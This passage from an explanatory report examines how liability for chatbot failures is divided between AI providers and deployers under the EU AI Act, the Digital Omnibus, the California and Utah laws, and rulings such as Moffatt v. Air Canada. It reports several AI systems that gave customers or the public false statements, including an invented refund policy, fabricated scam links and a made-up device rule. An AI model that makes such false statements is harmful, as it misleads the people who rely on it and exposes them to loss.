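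| Deployer of certain systems (Article 50) | Disclose deepfakes, tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |

"General-purpose model" means roughly what "foundation model" means elsewhere. Models with "systemic risk" are the most capable ones, whose failures could affect society widely. The high-risk rules probably don't apply to the retailer's refund assistant.

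The retailer still has duties under Article 50. It didn't train the model, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), an organisation that develops a chatbot under its own brand counts as a provider. It therefore has to make sure customers know they are writing to an AI system. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) notes an exception where this would already be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, but an email signed "Emma in customer support" would not meet that test.

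The retailer probably can't mark the text itself, so it would have to ask the model provider for a technical solution. Content generators on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

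Under Article 25, a deployer can also take on the much heavier duties of a high-risk system's provider. DATUREX's *Art. 25 AI Act* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

The third way is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the retailer's assistant is good at sorting emails, and the manager has it sort job applications for the Dublin shop too. The model and software stay the same, and the change looks like an edit to the prompt, but recruitment is a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the retailer would have to meet a provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

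The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and share the necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* sets out. However, the Act lifts this duty if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If a supplier's terms say this, the retailer could have all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

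Article 25 also covers guardrail vendors. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system have to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) cautions that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. A hiring tool might combine one company's model, another's guardrail and a third's database, with each supplier updating its part at a different time.

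Fine-tuning a model could also make the retailer the provider of a general-purpose model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand old emails would use far less.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts.

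The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonised standard in October 2026. The new dates will apply even if the remaining standards are late again, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system in use before the relevant date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years.

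From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists refusal training, runtime prompt guardrails, content filtering and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

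Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. A deployer who is using a system lawfully doesn't break it if the system lacks safeguards and produces an illegal image by accident. Lawmakers have thus put the duty to install safeguards on the system's provider, which may be a small company that sells an image app under its own name and rents the model from somebody else.

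### California and Utah

Two US states don't let companies defend themselves by blaming the AI. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself against a claim for harm by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that another company was partly at fault. A retailer could therefore point to the provider's mistakes, but a court would have to decide how much blame each deserves.

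Under Utah's 2024 law on generative AI, amended in 2025, a business that uses AI with consumers has to disclose it if a customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a person. If the AI makes a statement that breaks consumer protection law, the business can't use the AI's role as a defence.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a deployer's responsibility came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and customers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied in time.

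The chatbot gave a false answer to an ordinary question, without any jailbreak or prompt injection. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal explains that a claim of negligent misrepresentation has five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, make an untrue or misleading statement, and be negligent in making it. The customer must reasonably rely on the statement and lose money as a result. The tribunal found all five. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

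Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal remarked that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, a phrase often misattributed to the airline. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

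The ruling has become a standard reference. In October 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still used it as the starting point for South African companies. But the ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. Business Law Today acknowledges that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

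The Air Canada ruling also doesn't settle anything specific to foundation models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody asked whether a supplier should share the cost.

The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. The claim required negligence, so the ruling doesn't make a company liable for every false answer. A retailer that had tested its assistant against the current returns policy and checked its replies with a guardrail would have a better defence, but the decision doesn't establish how much testing is enough. A contract term might also help, but Air Canada tried to rely on one without giving the tribunal a copy.

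### A court in Munich

In June 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, with no basis in the cited sources. Google argued that users could check the sources themselves. The court rejected this argument, as the Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar one, and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. According to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*, the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

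The case extends the reasoning to generated text and to people who never used the product. It doesn't divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer, because Google was both.

Courts haven't ruled on other failures. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, a coding software company, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. A co-founder corrected the error publicly, but the false rule had already spread online (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026).

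### Should providers or deployers carry more?

Norhashim reports that the participants in Singapore debated which kind of supplier a model developer resembles. Suppose a factory buys steel and thermostats to make kettles. If a kettle rusts because the factory chose the wrong grade of steel, few people would blame the steelworks. If it overheats because of a hidden flaw in the thermostat's design, the thermostat's maker should be responsible. A foundation model is like steel in that it has many uses its maker doesn't choose. But it is also like a thermostat, because its behaviour depends on design decisions that often only its maker knows about.

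One argument for giving providers more responsibility is that they know how they trained the model and can correct a fault for every deployer at once. If 10,000 shops each spend 20 hours testing the same model for the same weakness, they use 200,000 hours, and none of them can retrain it. Norhashim notes that developers are often best placed to make changes when a failure is systemic.

Marcus, in *Google liable for hallucinations*, argues that it is unfair for companies to advertise astonishingly clever machines and then blame users for believing them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to hold chatbot makers accountable. These arguments are strongest when the maker also runs the product, as Google does, and apply less easily to a shop that gives another company's model a payment credential.

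The opposing argument is that the deployer is responsible because it chose how to use the model. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, consider an AI agent to be the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that would answer for a human employee's mistake should also answer for the software that replaces the employee. The deployer also knows its own rules and customers, which the provider doesn't. If the provider had to pay for every deployer's mistakes, it might refuse more requests or stop serving small customers.

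Deployers object that they can't manage risks they can't see. Roundtable participants discussed whether access to detailed information should change the division of responsibility. If the developer publishes how a model works, as with some open models, deployers can examine it and there is less reason to hold the developer liable. By the same reasoning, a developer that keeps the details secret should bear more liability. A grant from Google's charitable arm paid for the roundtable, but the roundtable's report describes the interests of both sides.

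Which company is more responsible depends on the failure. If a customer gets instructions for making poison from the shop's assistant, and the same request works in other shops' assistants, the main fault is in the model or the provider's filters. If the assistant refunds the wrong customer because the shop never checked whose order it was, the main fault is the shop's. The provider and the shop are both partly responsible for the leaked order history.

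The customer shouldn't have to work out who is responsible. There is a good argument for letting her claim from the shop, which she can identify, and letting the shop recover some of the money from a supplier at fault. But liability caps in standard contracts limit how much the shop can recover. Unless the law or a negotiated contract changes those caps, the shop can end up paying for faults that only the provider could have found.

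### Deployers too small to test

A shop with three employees can't do what CoSAI recommends. CoSAI's plan calls for 30 days of assessment, 90 days of implementation and a year of further work, and its model committee has a sponsor and five leads, which is more people than the shop employs.

The shop can reduce the work by giving the assistant less to do. If it gets ten refund requests a day, the assistant can draft the replies and prepare the refunds, and the owner can approve each one. The assistant then doesn't need a payment credential, and at a minute each, the approvals take ten minutes a day. The owner would still have to compare each refund with the order record and read the draft replies to catch false promises.

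When a shop buys a finished support product, the vendor takes on much of the technical work and can spread the cost of testing over many clients. The shop should ask the vendor for its test results and try a few dozen questions about the shop's own returns policy, which no outside test will cover. Under the reasoning in Moffatt, the shop is still responsible to its customers for false statements on its website, whoever built the chatbot.

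Insurance can cover some of what remains. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025, Lloyd's of London, through a company called Armilla, launched policies covering legal claims from people harmed by an underperforming AI product. Norhashim says insurance works best when there is enough information about the risk, and warns that insured companies may take less care. A small shop has little data on how often its assistant fails, so an insurer may rely on the supplier's tests as well.

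The AI Act has simpler documentation requirements and lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus extends these to companies with fewer than 750 employees, within certain financial limits. This reduces paperwork but doesn't give a small company the ability to test a model. Publishing test results for common uses such as customer support, including the system prompt and tools in each test, would help more because thousands of companies could start from the same evidence.
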